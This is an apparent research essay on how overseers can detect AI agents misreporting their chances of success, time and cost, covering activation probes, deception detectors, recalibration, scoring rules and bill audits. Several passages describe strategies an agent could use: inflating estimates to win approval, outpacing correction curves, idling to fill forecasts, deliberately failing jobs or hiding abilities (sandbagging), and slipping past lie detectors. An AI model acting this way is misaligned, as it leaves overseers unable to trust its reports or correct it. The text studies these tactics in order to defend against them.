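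Better ranking is stronger evidence that the activations hold information missing from the statements, because rescaling can't improve ranking. Both GLM probes ranked forecasts better than the statements did. After the researchers removed cases where the written reasoning had already revealed the answer or the probability, the advantage remained statistically clear only for GLM-4.5-Air.

A probe trained on outcomes estimates the true chance of success from whatever the activations contain, so even a good probe doesn't measure the agent's belief directly. The difference between the stated figure and the probe's figure therefore approximates the whole error, *r* − *p*, rather than the reporting gap, *r* − *b*. Suppose an agent believes it has a 0.90 chance of fixing the login bug and reports that figure honestly, and its activations identify the code repository. If the probe was trained on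 records showing that the agent fixes 60% of bugs in that repository, it may output 0.60, even though the agent has never seen those records. The 0.30 difference is then entirely belief error.

### Difficulty or self-knowledge

Researchers can check a probe by comparing it with a predictor that doesn't use the model's internal states. In *Knowing Without Naming*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 2,406 definitions in English and Chinese and asked them to name the word each one defined. They counted a failure only when a model missed the word in all 21 attempts. Probes told failures from successes better than chance, but simple measures of difficulty often did better. Four features of the item beat every probe in Chinese, and the average failure rate of the other five models on the same word beat every probe in both languages. Xia and colleagues therefore treat their probe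 as a practical warning signal, not as evidence that a model knows its own state.

Probes on agents can seem to perform well until researchers control for task difficulty. Silva, Tu and Monperrus (2026), in *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents*, found that probes could predict whether an agent's current code passed its tests, with an AUROC of up to 0.83. They also predicted the results of edits better than chance up to about 25 steps ahead. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, used probes to predict from the first round whether small agents would fail at a crafting game or a simulated shopping task. They tested the probes on new tasks, but a probe can still do well on these by detecting which are hard.

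*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two repair tasks from the web framework Django. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that assigns every attempt its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but it can't distinguish failed attempts from successful ones within either task.

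They then trained probes on runs published by Silva and colleagues, in which two models attempted 500 software tasks ten times each. When they compared only attempts at the same task, the probes' average AUROC over the first ten turns was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. Across all tasks, a baseline using only the run's length so far beat the best probe for the one model they tested this way. The activations also identified the repository almost perfectly, so the invented case of the login bug is plausible.

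Stated confidence can have the same weakness. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), an untrained agent's confidence during household tasks separated successful from failed attempts at the same task with an AUROC of about 0.65, which was worse than using the number of steps taken so far.

These results matter less for a forecast made before work begins, when the task's difficulty is most of what anyone can know. At that stage, some probes beat a simple baseline. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for a probe applied before the model wrote any code, against 0.657 for prompt length alone. Prediction is harder when the model reasons at length, perhaps because the outcome then depends on steps it hasn't taken yet. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), a simple probe scored 0.64 on one model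 at its highest reasoning setting, and a more flexible probe scored 0.76.

None of these probe studies compared a probe with an agent's own estimate of its chance of completing a task. That is the test an overseer most needs for such estimates, and it still seems to be missing. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) came fairly close. They trained probes on three small coding models working in Bash, SQL and Python, and the better of their two internal methods had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.84 for every combination of model and language. But they compared it with token probabilities and features of the transcript, and never asked the agents how likely they were to succeed.

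### When the signal doesn't reach the words

If a probe finds information that the model's statement lacks, the model may have failed to express it, with no gain or intention involved.

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) gave small models chains of arithmetic problems in which they had replaced an earlier answer with a wrong one. Their probes detected the altered answers with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, and above 0.91 for types of error the probes had not been trained on. The models that ran without extended reasoning never expressed doubt in their ordinary answers. When the researchers required confidence scores, the scores collapsed to two extreme values, and the models were wrong about equally often at both.

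The same probes performed at chance when Goel and colleagues used them to predict whether the altered step would spoil the final answer, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.53. The probes found a sign of the error in the activations but no usable forecast of failure. An overseer who took that sign as proof that the model knew it would fail would accuse it of hiding something it may never have worked out.

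Before each naming attempt in the word-naming study, Xia and colleagues asked the model how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. Its written rating from 0 to 100 predicted success at naming no better than chance. When they asked for a yes or no instead, the probability that the model gave to "Yes" predicted success reliably better than chance. Both versions asked about recognising a word, while the outcome was naming it. This mismatch may have weakened both measures, but it can't explain why only the written rating failed.

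Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tried to fix a model's failure to report the confidence information in its internal states. Before training, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.554, whereas probes of its internal states scored between 0.619 and 0.837 on the same questions. Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 other questions ten times each, then trained it to state a confidence that matched how often it had been right. On new questions the AUROC rose to 0.774, while a copy trained on shuffled confidence figures stayed at chance.

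After this crude repair, the model almost always stated a confidence of either 5% or 95%, and its accuracy fell by 7.5 percentage points. Cacioli's first attempt, which was preregistered, had made the confidence statements worse. It left out the questions that the model usually got wrong, so nearly every training example showed high confidence. The later success suggests that the model had lacked a way to express its uncertainty, although this kind of training could also remove a habit of inflating confidence.

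A model's stated confidence may also be a fair report of something other than its chance of being right. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was much more closely related to whether the model later committed to its answer than to whether the answer was correct. This may be partly because the model used its stated confidence to decide whether to commit. Kumaran and colleagues likewise found that activations that explained stated confidence well predicted correctness poorly, with an AUROC of at most 0.59. An overseer who asks an agent how likely it is to be right may therefore get a figure, such as 0.90, that expresses the agent's readiness to go ahead.

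Prompt wording can also widen the gap between a model's stated and internal confidence. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* compared the stated confidence of 30 models with internal measures, chiefly the probability each model gave its chosen answer. On individual questions, the correlation averaged only 0.135. Some prompt cues, including criticism, approval and even irrelevant text, raised stated confidence and weakened its link with the internal probabilities. Asking the models to reflect those probabilities didn't significantly help. The researchers call stated confidence a lossy channel. It is hard to see what a model could gain by sounding surer after irrelevant text, so a gap that widens for this reason is poor evidence of strategic misreporting.

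### A gap that grows when inflation pays

A probe would be more useful in combination with the incentive test. For each task, the overseer would record the stated figure *r* and the probe's figure *s* in a neutral session and in one that rewards high estimates, then calculate

$$\text{growth in gap} = (r_{\text{reward}} - s_{\text{reward}}) - (r_{\text{neutral}} - s_{\text{neutral}})$$

Suppose the agent states 0.80 for the login bug in the neutral session and the probe gives 0.65. In the session with the reward, the agent states 0.92 and the probe gives 0.66, so the gap grows from 0.15 to 0.26. Any constant error in the probe cancels when the two gaps are compared, as does a constant habit of overstatement. The steady probe reading also makes it less likely that the reward changed the agent's view of its chances, a possibility in the mathematics experiment by Arghal and colleagues. The overseer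 would still need to match the tone of the sessions and reverse the reward.

Some evidence suggests that a probe's output moves when a model's forecast really changes. When researchers in the forecasting study removed genuine news articles from prompts or added misleading ones, the probe's figure moved in the same direction as the stated forecast in 84% of cases. If a reward moved the stated figure but not the probe's, the natural explanation would be a change in reporting.

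That inference fails if the probe stops working on prompts that mention rewards. A probe trained in neutral sessions might respond to the unfamiliar wording, or miss a real change in belief. The overseer should run the tasks under both prompts and check that the probe still predicts the outcomes. None of the studies discussed here ran this combined test on self-estimates.

### Written reasoning as evidence

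Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose an agent writes that its chance of success is about 0.60, notes that approval requires 0.80, and then reports 0.85. The overseer can see the belief, the motive and the misreport in one transcript, which is better evidence than any probe reading. In *Did you lie?*, models trained to have hidden behaviours discussed them openly in their reasoning and then denied them when asked. A written motive isn't conclusive, because the agent may be playing a role assigned in its prompt.

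The absence of a motive in the written reasoning proves much less, because information can influence a forecast without visibly changing the reasoning. In the forecasting study, the researchers removed one news article at a time from the prompts for 354 questions. In 460 cases the removal moved the stated forecast by more than 0.05, and in 107 of those (23%) the written reasoning changed no more than it does between two ordinary runs.

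The model mentioned what had influenced it more often when text was added. When researchers planted a misleading article, the model adopted its claims and openly cited it on 81% of questions, and adopted them without mentioning it on 2.5%. An approval rule in a prompt resembles a planted article more than a missing one, so an agent influenced by the rule might well mention it, but this is a guess because the experiment involved no incentives.

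The reasoning may sometimes not contain the source of the confidence. When the researchers made a larger Eternis model answer without reasoning, it stated almost the same confidence as when it reasoned first, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the main test questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

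### Validating a detector of misreporting

Researchers can train a probe to predict success using only outcomes as labels, but training one to detect misreporting requires examples of statements they already know to be honest or deceptive. They usually get these examples by training or instructing models to deceive.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) tested detectors on eight models trained to have a hidden goal and deny it. One probe separated the denials from honest answers with a median AUROC of 0.91, and the models' self-reports did equally well. Four kinds of probe all did worst on the model that underperformed in mathematics, with AUROCs between 0.60 and 0.64. A detector with a high average score can therefore still be poor at detecting misreports about ability, the kind closest to self-estimates.

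When researchers instruct a model to lie, the probe may learn to recognise the instruction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) shows how misleading this can be. Suppose half the test prompts ask for honesty and half for deception, and the model lies at rates $d_{\text{honest}}$ and $d_{\text{deceptive}}$. A probe that detects nothing except the instruction will agree with the correct label at the rate

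$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_{\text{honest}}) + d_{\text{deceptive}}\right]$$

If the model always follows its instructions, the rate is 100%, and the probe looks like a perfect lie detector. If the model lies 10% of the time when told to be honest and 60% when told to deceive, the rate falls to 75%. A fair test therefore needs prompts where the model does not follow the instruction.

Lie detectors do much worse on lies that nobody requested. The detector in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) separated instructed lies from truthful answers almost perfectly, but at the same alarm threshold it flagged only 9% of the spontaneous lies told by an 8-billion-parameter model and 2% of those told by a 70-billion-parameter one.

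Detectors would ideally be trained on examples of spontaneous strategic deception, but these are difficult to label. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* compares the problem to interpreting the behaviour of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. The dog may want its owner to believe it needs the toilet, or may only have learned that whining opens the door. One way to find out is to see whether it stops whining when the owner is plainly sceptical. A model's false statement is equally ambiguous, and anyone labelling it must also establish that the model believed otherwise when it made the statement. Training a model to deceive doesn't solve this, because its motives and beliefs are just as uncertain. The researchers argue that labels taken from written reasoning work for current models but may not be enough for future ones.

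Detecting strategic misreporting of self-estimates requires somewhat less, because an agent can misreport strategically without any view of the overseer's mind. A researcher therefore doesn't have to settle the question about the dog. But a detector has to learn from individual estimates, and the incentive test gives only noisy labels for those.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) found that auditors couldn't consistently tell models that were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, from benign ones.

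### The cost of false accusations

An overseer who wrongly decides an agent is lying may take work away from the best agent available, or spend money on honesty training when the agent needed better calibration. If a developer penalises every estimate that a detector flags, an agent that correctly states a confidence of 0.90 may learn to report a lower number.

A detector with a high AUROC can still produce more false alarms than correct detections when misreporting is rare. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports a probe for falsified statements by tool-using agents with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, and 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If a detector for self-estimates performed equally well and 10 of 1,000 estimates were misreported, the looser threshold would catch about six of them and wrongly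 flag about 20 honest estimates. The stricter one would catch about two and wrongly flag about ten, so a larger share of its flags would be wrong.

Those figures don't show that the probe detected private beliefs either. The researchers replayed a Gemini agent's transcripts through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and applied the probe to GLM's activations, so the signs of falsification must have been in the transcripts. Detecting those signs is useful for auditing, but an inflated estimate of 0.90 for the login bug looks the same in a transcript as an honest one.

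Showing that false alarms are rare also takes a lot of data. Ruan and colleagues calculated how much for probes that stop failing runs early, where a false alarm stops a run that would have succeeded. To be 95% confident that a probe lets at least 98% of good runs continue, a tester needs at least 149 good runs with no false alarms. For 99%, the tester needs 299, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to honest estimates, but an overseer would first need 299 estimates that she already knew to be honest.

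## What a track record can and cannot show

An overseer who can't look inside an agent can still record each estimate and its outcome. Once she has enough of these pairs, she can correct the agent's next estimate without knowing why the earlier ones were wrong. Because the same correction works on honest overconfidence, a trained habit and steady strategic inflation, she can't use it to determine which of them she is correcting.

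### Correcting estimates from past results

To recalibrate an agent, the overseer fits a curve that turns each stated probability into the success rate that has gone with it, then reads new estimates off the curve. A common choice is

$$\log\frac{q}{1-q} = a + b\,\log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

where *r* is the stated chance, *q* the corrected one, and *a* and *b* the values that best fit the past results. If *a* is 0 and *b* is 1, the estimate stays as it was. In the simplest case she needs no curve. If the agent stated 0.90 on 100 similar jobs and finished 60 of them, she reads its next 0.90 as 0.60, give or take about 0.10. With only 20 past jobs the margin would be about 0.21.

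Barkan and colleagues had estimates and results for the same programming problems, so they could calculate how much recalibration helps. In a companion analysis, they simulated contracts on the same terms as in their experiment, but used a fixed rule that accepted a contract if the model's stated chance of success was above a cut-off. If the estimates are taken at face value, the right cut-off is 0.50. GPT-4.1 was so overconfident that this rule accepted every contract and made no profit. When the researchers chose the cut-off from the model's actual results, it rose to 0.97, and the rule earned about a tenth of the reward per contract from the same estimates, compared with half for perfect self-knowledge.

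Even that tenth is somewhat overstated, because they chose the cut-off using the same results they used to measure the profit. The gain also disappeared when most contracts were solvable or most were not. In those cases, recalibrated estimates did no better than accepting or declining everything.

A correction can also go wrong when the work changes. Suppose an agent states a 0.90 chance of success on 60% of the jobs it will finish and on 40% of those it will fail. If it finishes half the jobs in a backlog, a job it rates at 0.90 has a 60% chance of success. On a harder backlog where it finishes a fifth of the jobs, that chance falls to 27%, although the agent is no worse at telling the two kinds of job apart. The record covers one model, one set of tools and one mix of work, so if the vendor updates the model, the overseer's record may no longer describe the agent in use.

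### How many results it takes

It doesn't take many jobs to catch a large overstatement. Suppose an agent claims to finish 80% of jobs of a certain kind but really finishes 60%. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of catching it, the overseer needs about

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{0.8\times0.2} + 0.84\sqrt{0.6\times0.4}}{0.8-0.6}\right)^2 \approx 29$$

jobs. She rejects the claim if the agent finishes 19 or fewer. An agent that really finished 80% would do that badly just under 5% of the time, and one that finished 60% would do so 79% of the time. Smaller overstatements take much longer to catch. If the true rate were 70%, she would need about 109 jobs.

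After those 29 jobs she knows that the claim was too high, but not why. If she ran only the jobs with attractive estimates, the agent may not even be biased, as with the list of open conjectures. The same can happen with costs. Suppose ten jobs will each cost $10, and the agent quotes $8 for five and $12 for the other five. Its quotes are right on average, but if she approves only those under $10, every job she runs will cost 25% more than the agent said. *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) proves that this happens whenever forecasts are noisy and influence which projects go ahead, and that stricter selection makes the apparent bias worse. An agent that knew how noisy its guesses were would have quoted closer to $10 each time, so this agent made an error of judgment, but it was neither optimistic nor deceitful. The overseer can guard against being misled by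 running a few jobs at random, whatever their estimates.

### Optimism or deception in public works

Transport planners have argued for decades about whether inaccurate forecasts are honest mistakes or strategic misreporting. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) compared forecast and final construction costs for 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Costs exceeded the forecast in 86% of them. The average overrun across the whole sample was 28%, with averages of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Forecasts hadn't become more accurate over 70 years.

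From this record they concluded that the best explanation was "strategic misrepresentation, i.e., lying". They reasoned that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost, and that a profession that was merely too optimistic should have learned better in 70 years. They said that this wasn't final proof. Their most direct evidence of intent came from outside the record, in Martin Wachs's interviews with planners and engineers, who admitted that they had "cooked" forecasts to get projects started. Wachs had only a small sample and called most of his evidence circumstantial.

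Neither half of the statistical argument carries over well to AI agents. Selection can skew honest errors in one direction, as Eliasson and Fosgerau pointed out in reply, though they also said there was substantial evidence that deception occurs. A failure to learn is less suspicious in an agent that starts each session with no memory of the last. Some models in the contract experiment kept overestimating themselves even when they could see their earlier failures and gained nothing by overestimating.

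Later work focused on when each explanation is likely rather than which one is true. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) sorts forecasters by how good their feedback is and how well their interests match those of the people who rely on their forecasts.

| | Interests match | Interests conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Good feedback | little bias (weather forecasters) | mostly deception (release dates for computer games) |
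| Poor feedback | mostly delusion (small entrepreneurs) | both (large rail projects) |

Comparing rail and road projects comes close to a natural test of incentives. Rail projects usually compete with one another for grants, while road money tends to arrive as a block, so a road promoter gains less from a low estimate. In a study of 234 projects, people named deliberately slanted forecasts as a main cause of inaccurate traffic forecasts for 25% of rail projects and no road projects. But, as Flyvbjerg and his co-authors acknowledge, planners also build roads more often and so have more chances to learn. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) proposes that bias comes mainly from optimism in small projects and from misrepresentation in big, politically important ones. By that reasoning, an agent's estimate for a $2 bug fix is unlikely to be strategic, unless training had already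 rewarded the agent for winning approval.

Other researchers reject the framework. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018), in *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, called the choice between error and lie a false one. TransportXtra's *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* quotes them as saying "no evidence at all" supports delusion and deception as the main explanations. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and Budzier (2018), in *Five things you should know about cost overrun*, responded by listing bad practices, such as mixing inconsistent baselines and removing outliers. Love, Ika and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2019), in *On de-bunking ‘fake news’ in a post truth era*, replied that the data behind the optimism explanation were themselves artifacts of method.

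Part of the dispute is about which forecast to compare with the final cost. The 2002 study used the estimate available when officials decided to build. Critics objected that projects change afterwards. Los Angeles, for instance, added safer crossings and new fences to a light-rail line, so the finished line wasn't the one in the forecast. The researchers replied that promoters often leave such items out on purpose and add them piece by piece. Agents will raise the same problem whenever a user changes the request partway through a run, so an overseer should save the estimate she approved together with the exact wording of the job.

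More projects probably wouldn't settle the dispute, because the record contains what forecasters said and what the projects cost, but not what the forecasters believed.

### Replacing the estimate with similar cases

Planners can improve a forecast without settling why it was wrong. Reference-class forecasting starts from the results of similar finished projects, which its proponents call the outside view, instead of from the details of the new one. In the version that Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo describe, the forecaster picks a class of comparable past projects, lays out how they turned out, and guesses where the new one belongs among them. She then estimates how well such guesses have matched results in the past, as a correlation $\rho$, and pulls her guess towards the class average:

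$$\text{forecast} = \text{average} + \rho\,(\text{guess} - \text{average})$$

With an average cost of $7 billion for rail projects in the class, a guess of $4 billion and a $\rho$ of 0.6, the forecast is $5.2 billion.

The UK Department for Transport uses a simpler form, adding a percentage to the promoter's figure. A funder willing to accept an even chance of an overrun adds 15% to a road budget and 40% to a rail budget. Cutting the risk on a road to 20% means adding 32%. A 2004 review applied the method to a proposed tram line in Edinburgh, for which the promoters had a base cost of £255 million and had allowed 25% on top. Using a class of 46 rail projects, the review estimated that the line needed a budget of £357 million for an even chance of staying within it, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The line was still unbuilt when Flyvbjerg and his co-authors described the case, so it shows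 how the method changes a budget but not how accurate the new budget was.

For the login bug, suppose that similar jobs have cost $3.80 on average, the agent quotes $2, and the correlation between its quotes and its costs is 0.4, about the best that coding agents managed when forecasting their token use. The overseer should budget $3.08. This rule reduces the agent's incentive to quote low but doesn't remove it, since each dollar the agent takes off its quote lowers her budget by only 40 cents. If the agent's quotes are all too low, she should correct for that before applying the rule.

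She shouldn't ignore the agent altogether, because in the TokenCast tests GPT-5.4's forecast before a run was more accurate than always guessing the past median. Eliasson and Fosgerau point out that applying a uniform percentage makes the total budget more realistic but leaves the ranking of projects unchanged, so it improves the choice between them only where different classes of project have different known biases. The shift-or-signal test showed the same limit in reviewers who lowered all their estimates by about the same amount.

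### When the agent learns the correction

A correction based on past reports assumes that the agent will keep reporting the same way. Suppose a strategic agent states 0.90 on jobs where it believes its chance is 0.60, and 0.97 on the few it is nearly sure of. The overseer's curve maps 0.90 to 0.60 and 0.97 to 0.95. Once the agent works this out, it can state 0.97 on the doubtful jobs too. Her curve will be wrong until enough of those jobs have failed, and after she refits it, the agent can raise its estimates again. Eventually it states 1.00 for every job, and she can infer only its average success rate from its reports.

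How an agent reacts to the correction is informative, though. An overseer could tell the agent that its 0.90 estimates have come true 60% of the time and see what it reports next. A strategic agent has a reason to report higher estimates. An honest agent that takes the news seriously should report lower ones, and the overseer must then stop applying the old correction curve or she will correct the same error twice. An agent with a fixed habit will keep reporting as before.

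None of these reactions is conclusive. An honest agent may fail to learn, as GPT-4.1 did with its contracts, and so look like a habitual misreporter. A patient misreporter may lower its estimates for a while to look honest. And if the agent knows that she reads 0.90 as 0.60, it can accurately convey 0.60 by stating 0.90. She can avoid that last confusion by asking for the true chance and telling the agent that she will start a fresh record.

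### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A good calibration record doesn't prove that an agent knows much about its tasks. An agent can be well calibrated by always stating its average success rate, provided it knows that average and the average doesn't change. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that good calibration requires neither condition. Their forecaster knows nothing about future outcomes, yet its long-run calibration error can be made arbitrarily small on any sequence of successes and failures, even one chosen by an opponent who knows its method.

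A forecaster can stay well calibrated by basing its forecasts on its own record. Suppose it uses only the figures 0, 0.1, 0.2, up to 1. If past outcomes at one of these figures match it, the forecaster states that figure. Otherwise there must be two neighbouring figures, say 0.6 and 0.7, where forecasts of 0.6 have come true more than 60% of the time and forecasts of 0.7 less than 70%. The forecaster picks between them at random. A success then improves the record at 0.7 if it picked 0.7, but worsens the record at 0.6 if it picked 0.6. A failure does the reverse. With the right odds of picking each figure, the errors stay small compared with the number of forecasts.

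The theorem requires that the forecaster learn each result before making the next forecast and be able to randomise, and that the opponent fix each outcome without seeing the current random draw. The guarantee holds only over many rounds. Without randomness the method fails, because an opponent could make the task fail whenever the forecast was 0.5 or more and succeed whenever it was lower.

In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni extended the result from calibration to any test that runs for a fixed number of rounds, judges a forecaster only by its forecasts and the outcomes, and nearly always passes one who knows the true probabilities. If the tester rules out no pattern of outcomes in advance, a forecaster who knows nothing but the test can also pass it with high probability by randomising its forecasts.

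Few coding agents meet these conditions. An agent that starts each session without memory never sees its record, and an overseer's backlog isn't chosen to defeat the agent's forecasts. The theorems matter more for an agent that has memory and works for the same overseer for months. The overseer can make the trick much less useful by measuring discrimination as well as calibration, or by comparing the agent with a second forecaster on the same jobs. A forecaster that only adjusts its estimates to keep its record calibrated can't identify the jobs that will fail for reasons the record doesn't contain.

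### Estimates the agent can make true

Some agents can make their forecasts look accurate by changing the outcome. An agent that forecasts an hour for a 20-minute job can idle for the other 40 minutes, much as some agents slept until the requested time was up, and the overseer's record would show an accurate forecast. An agent can also reread files until it has spent an inflated budget. Some of the planners in the Wachs interviews said they gave low forecasts because a generous estimate would only encourage contractors to spend it.

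An agent can also manipulate its success rate, but only downwards. An agent that could finish 80% of its jobs can give each one a 60% chance of success, then deliberately fail a quarter of the jobs it could have finished. It then finishes 60% of its jobs, so its estimates are perfectly calibrated.

Collecting forecasts in separate sessions, as *AgentTime* did, makes padding easier to spot. If an agent usually takes an hour when it can see its one-hour forecast, and 20 minutes when it can't, the forecast is affecting how long it takes. An agent that honestly overestimates would finish early in both cases.

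Companies that charge for language models by the token face a similar temptation, because longer answers earn them more. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test for customers who see only the answers. The customer sends a question twice, the second time with an instruction that lengthens the answer. The instruction normally adds many tokens. A service that already pads its answers has less room to lengthen them, so the instruction adds only a few. On four open models the test caught padding about 85% of the time, with false alarms below 2%, and it flagged seven of 15 real services.

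The flag identifies unusually stretched answers but doesn't show why they were stretched. Chen and colleagues count any undisclosed lengthening, even if the provider meant it to improve the answers. The nearest equivalent test for an agent would be to ask for the same job in half the forecast time. If the work is just as good and the agent never finishes early unless asked, it has probably been stretching its work to fill the forecast time.

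### Claims of ability and claims of inability

An agent that claims an ability it lacks will fail when the overseer tests it. But if an agent says it can't do something and then fails the test, it may lack the ability or may have failed on purpose, and the two failures look the same.

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves a version of this for claims about telling two inputs apart. Suppose an agent says it can distinguish two versions of a file but can't. It must give the same reply to both, so if a test requires different replies and the examiner tries both files, the agent fails at least once. Now suppose the agent can tell the files apart but denies it. It can treat them as identical from then on, and no test of behaviour will expose it, because it will behave just like an agent that can't see the difference.

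The proof covers agents that carry no memory between tests and whose replies depend only on how they perceive the current input, which includes any random draw. The second half also assumes that the agent can work out and keep up a flawless imitation, so Mahran's result doesn't cover imperfect imitation. The theorem is about telling inputs apart, which may be necessary for a task but isn't enough to complete it. It therefore supports the asymmetry for the login bug without strictly proving it. In practice, a single success refutes a claim of inability, but the agent decides whether to succeed.

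Current models may not be good enough at the imitation. In their companion analysis, Barkan and his co-authors used models' own estimates to simulate deliberate underperformance. Each simulated model aimed for GPT-4.1's score on the programming problems and failed on purpose as often as its estimates implied it should. Overconfidence made all of them undershoot so far that they scored below the weakest model in the study, which would have looked suspicious. This protection would disappear if models estimated their own abilities more accurately.

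### Auditing a bill

Everything so far assumes the overseer can trust her record of what happened. For costs, that record usually comes from the provider's bill, and several groups have worked on ways to check it. The same text can be split into tokens in more than one way, so a provider could bill "Morocco" as three tokens when its model produced it as one.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, designed a statistical test for this. The auditor needs access to the model's next-token probabilities, from which she estimates how many tokens the model would use on average for each piece of text it returned. The excess of the billed number over that estimate is the evidence *E*. She keeps a running score that starts at 1 and updates after each answer:

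$$M_i = M_{i-1}\,(1 + \lambda E_i)$$

where *λ* is a small positive weight. If the provider is honest, *E* averages zero and the score has no tendency to rise. If the score ever passes 20, she flags the provider, and the chance of flagging an honest one is at most 5%, however long she goes on checking. In simulations with open models, the test caught over-reporting within about 70 answers and never flagged an honest provider. The researchers haven't tried it on real providers.

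An overseer can use the same score on self-estimates by replacing *E* with the stated chance minus the outcome. For an agent that always claims 80%, a weight of 1.25 works well. Each failure then doubles the score and each success cuts it by a quarter. If the agent really finishes 60% of its jobs, the score takes roughly 30 jobs to reach 20, about as many as the fixed test needs. But the overseer can check the score after each job, whereas the fixed test's 5% error rate holds only if she waits for all 29.

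Auditors can check a bill in ways they can't check a forecast. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the software that makes a call and the provider that accepts it both leave signed records. An auditor matches every accepted call on record to exactly one item on the bill, recomputes the charges and rejects the bill if anything is missing or counted twice. Independent evidence matters because *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest providers could over-report and still pass three recent audits, one of them statistical, that relied on evidence the providers themselves supplied.

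A single bill can be proved wrong because it covers tokens already used, but a single forecast almost never can, since a job with a 90% chance of success sometimes fails. Signed records also establish the correct bill regardless of what anyone believed, whereas the honesty of a forecast depends on what the agent believed, which no signed record shows. For the login job, the records could prove that it used 385,000 tokens, but not how many the agent expected when it forecast 118,000.

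## Scoring, auction and training methods that reward honest estimates

An overseer can also choose a payment rule under which the agent earns the most by reporting what it believes. An agent that pursues the payment then has no reason to misreport, so any remaining inflation in its estimates needs another explanation.

### Paying for a stated chance of success

Suppose an agent believes it has a 0.60 chance of fixing the login bug. One overseer pays it $1 minus the squared error of its estimate, a payment based on the Brier score. Another uses a linear payment, giving the agent its reported chance in dollars if it succeeds and $1 minus that amount if it fails.

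| Agent states | Brier payment: success / failure | Expected Brier payment | Expected linear payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | $0.75 / $0.75 | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| 0.60 | $0.84 / $0.64 | $0.76 | $0.52 |
| 0.90 | $0.99 / $0.19 | $0.67 | $0.58 |
| 1.00 | $1.00 / $0.00 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The agent does best by stating 0.60 to the first overseer and 1.00 to the second. To see why, suppose it raises its estimate *r* by one hundredth. Under the Brier payment, this adds about 2(1 − *r*) cents if the job succeeds and takes away about 2*r* cents if it fails. With a believed chance of *p*, the gain and the loss balance when

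$$p(1-r) = (1-p)\,r$$

which is true only at *r* = *p*. Under the linear payment, each hundredth adds one cent on success and takes one away on failure, whatever the estimate already is. An agent that thinks success is more likely than failure therefore goes all the way to 1.00, and one that thinks failure is more likely goes to 0.

If a high estimate also wins approval, the Brier payment alone isn't enough, and the overseer needs the higher approval bar described earlier.

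### Paying for time and cost estimates

Suppose each minute of overrun costs the agent 3 points and each unused minute of its estimate costs it 1. Adding a minute to the estimate saves 3 points if the run would have overrun, and costs 1 point if it wouldn't. If *F* is the chance that the run finishes within the estimate, the two balance when

$$3(1-F) = F, \quad\text{so}\quad F = 0.75$$

The best report is therefore the 75th percentile, the time within which the agent expects to finish three runs in four. If the agent thinks every time from 10 to 50 minutes is equally likely, it should report 40. It then loses 15 points on average, compared with 20 if it reports either 30 or 50. This is called quantile scoring, and other penalties give other percentiles. If each minute of overrun loses the agent *a* points and each unused minute loses it *b*, the best report is the time within which it thinks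 the run has an *a*/(*a* + *b*) chance of finishing.

An honest agent under the 3-to-1 rule will usually finish early, and an overseer who forgot which rule she had set could mistake this for padding. She can get the median instead by making the two penalties equal, or the average by penalising the squared error.

The rule also encourages the idling described earlier. An agent that states 40 minutes but could finish in 20 loses 20 points if it stops at 20 and none if it waits until 40.

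### The Soviet bonus scheme

Soviet planners had a similar problem with factory managers, who understated what they could produce so that they would get easy targets. In 1976 Weitzman, in *The new Soviet incentive model*, analysed a reform from 1971 that let each enterprise choose its own target. Every extra unit it promised raised its bonus by *β*. Every unit it produced beyond its target earned a smaller amount *α*, and every unit it fell short cost a larger amount *γ*. An enterprise certain of its output earns most by promising exactly that. An uncertain one should choose the target that it has the following chance of reaching:

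$$P(\text{output reaches target}) = \frac{\gamma-\beta}{\gamma-\alpha}$$

The official standards set *α* at least 30% below *β* and *γ* at least 30% above *β*. If both gaps are exactly 30%, the best target is the median.

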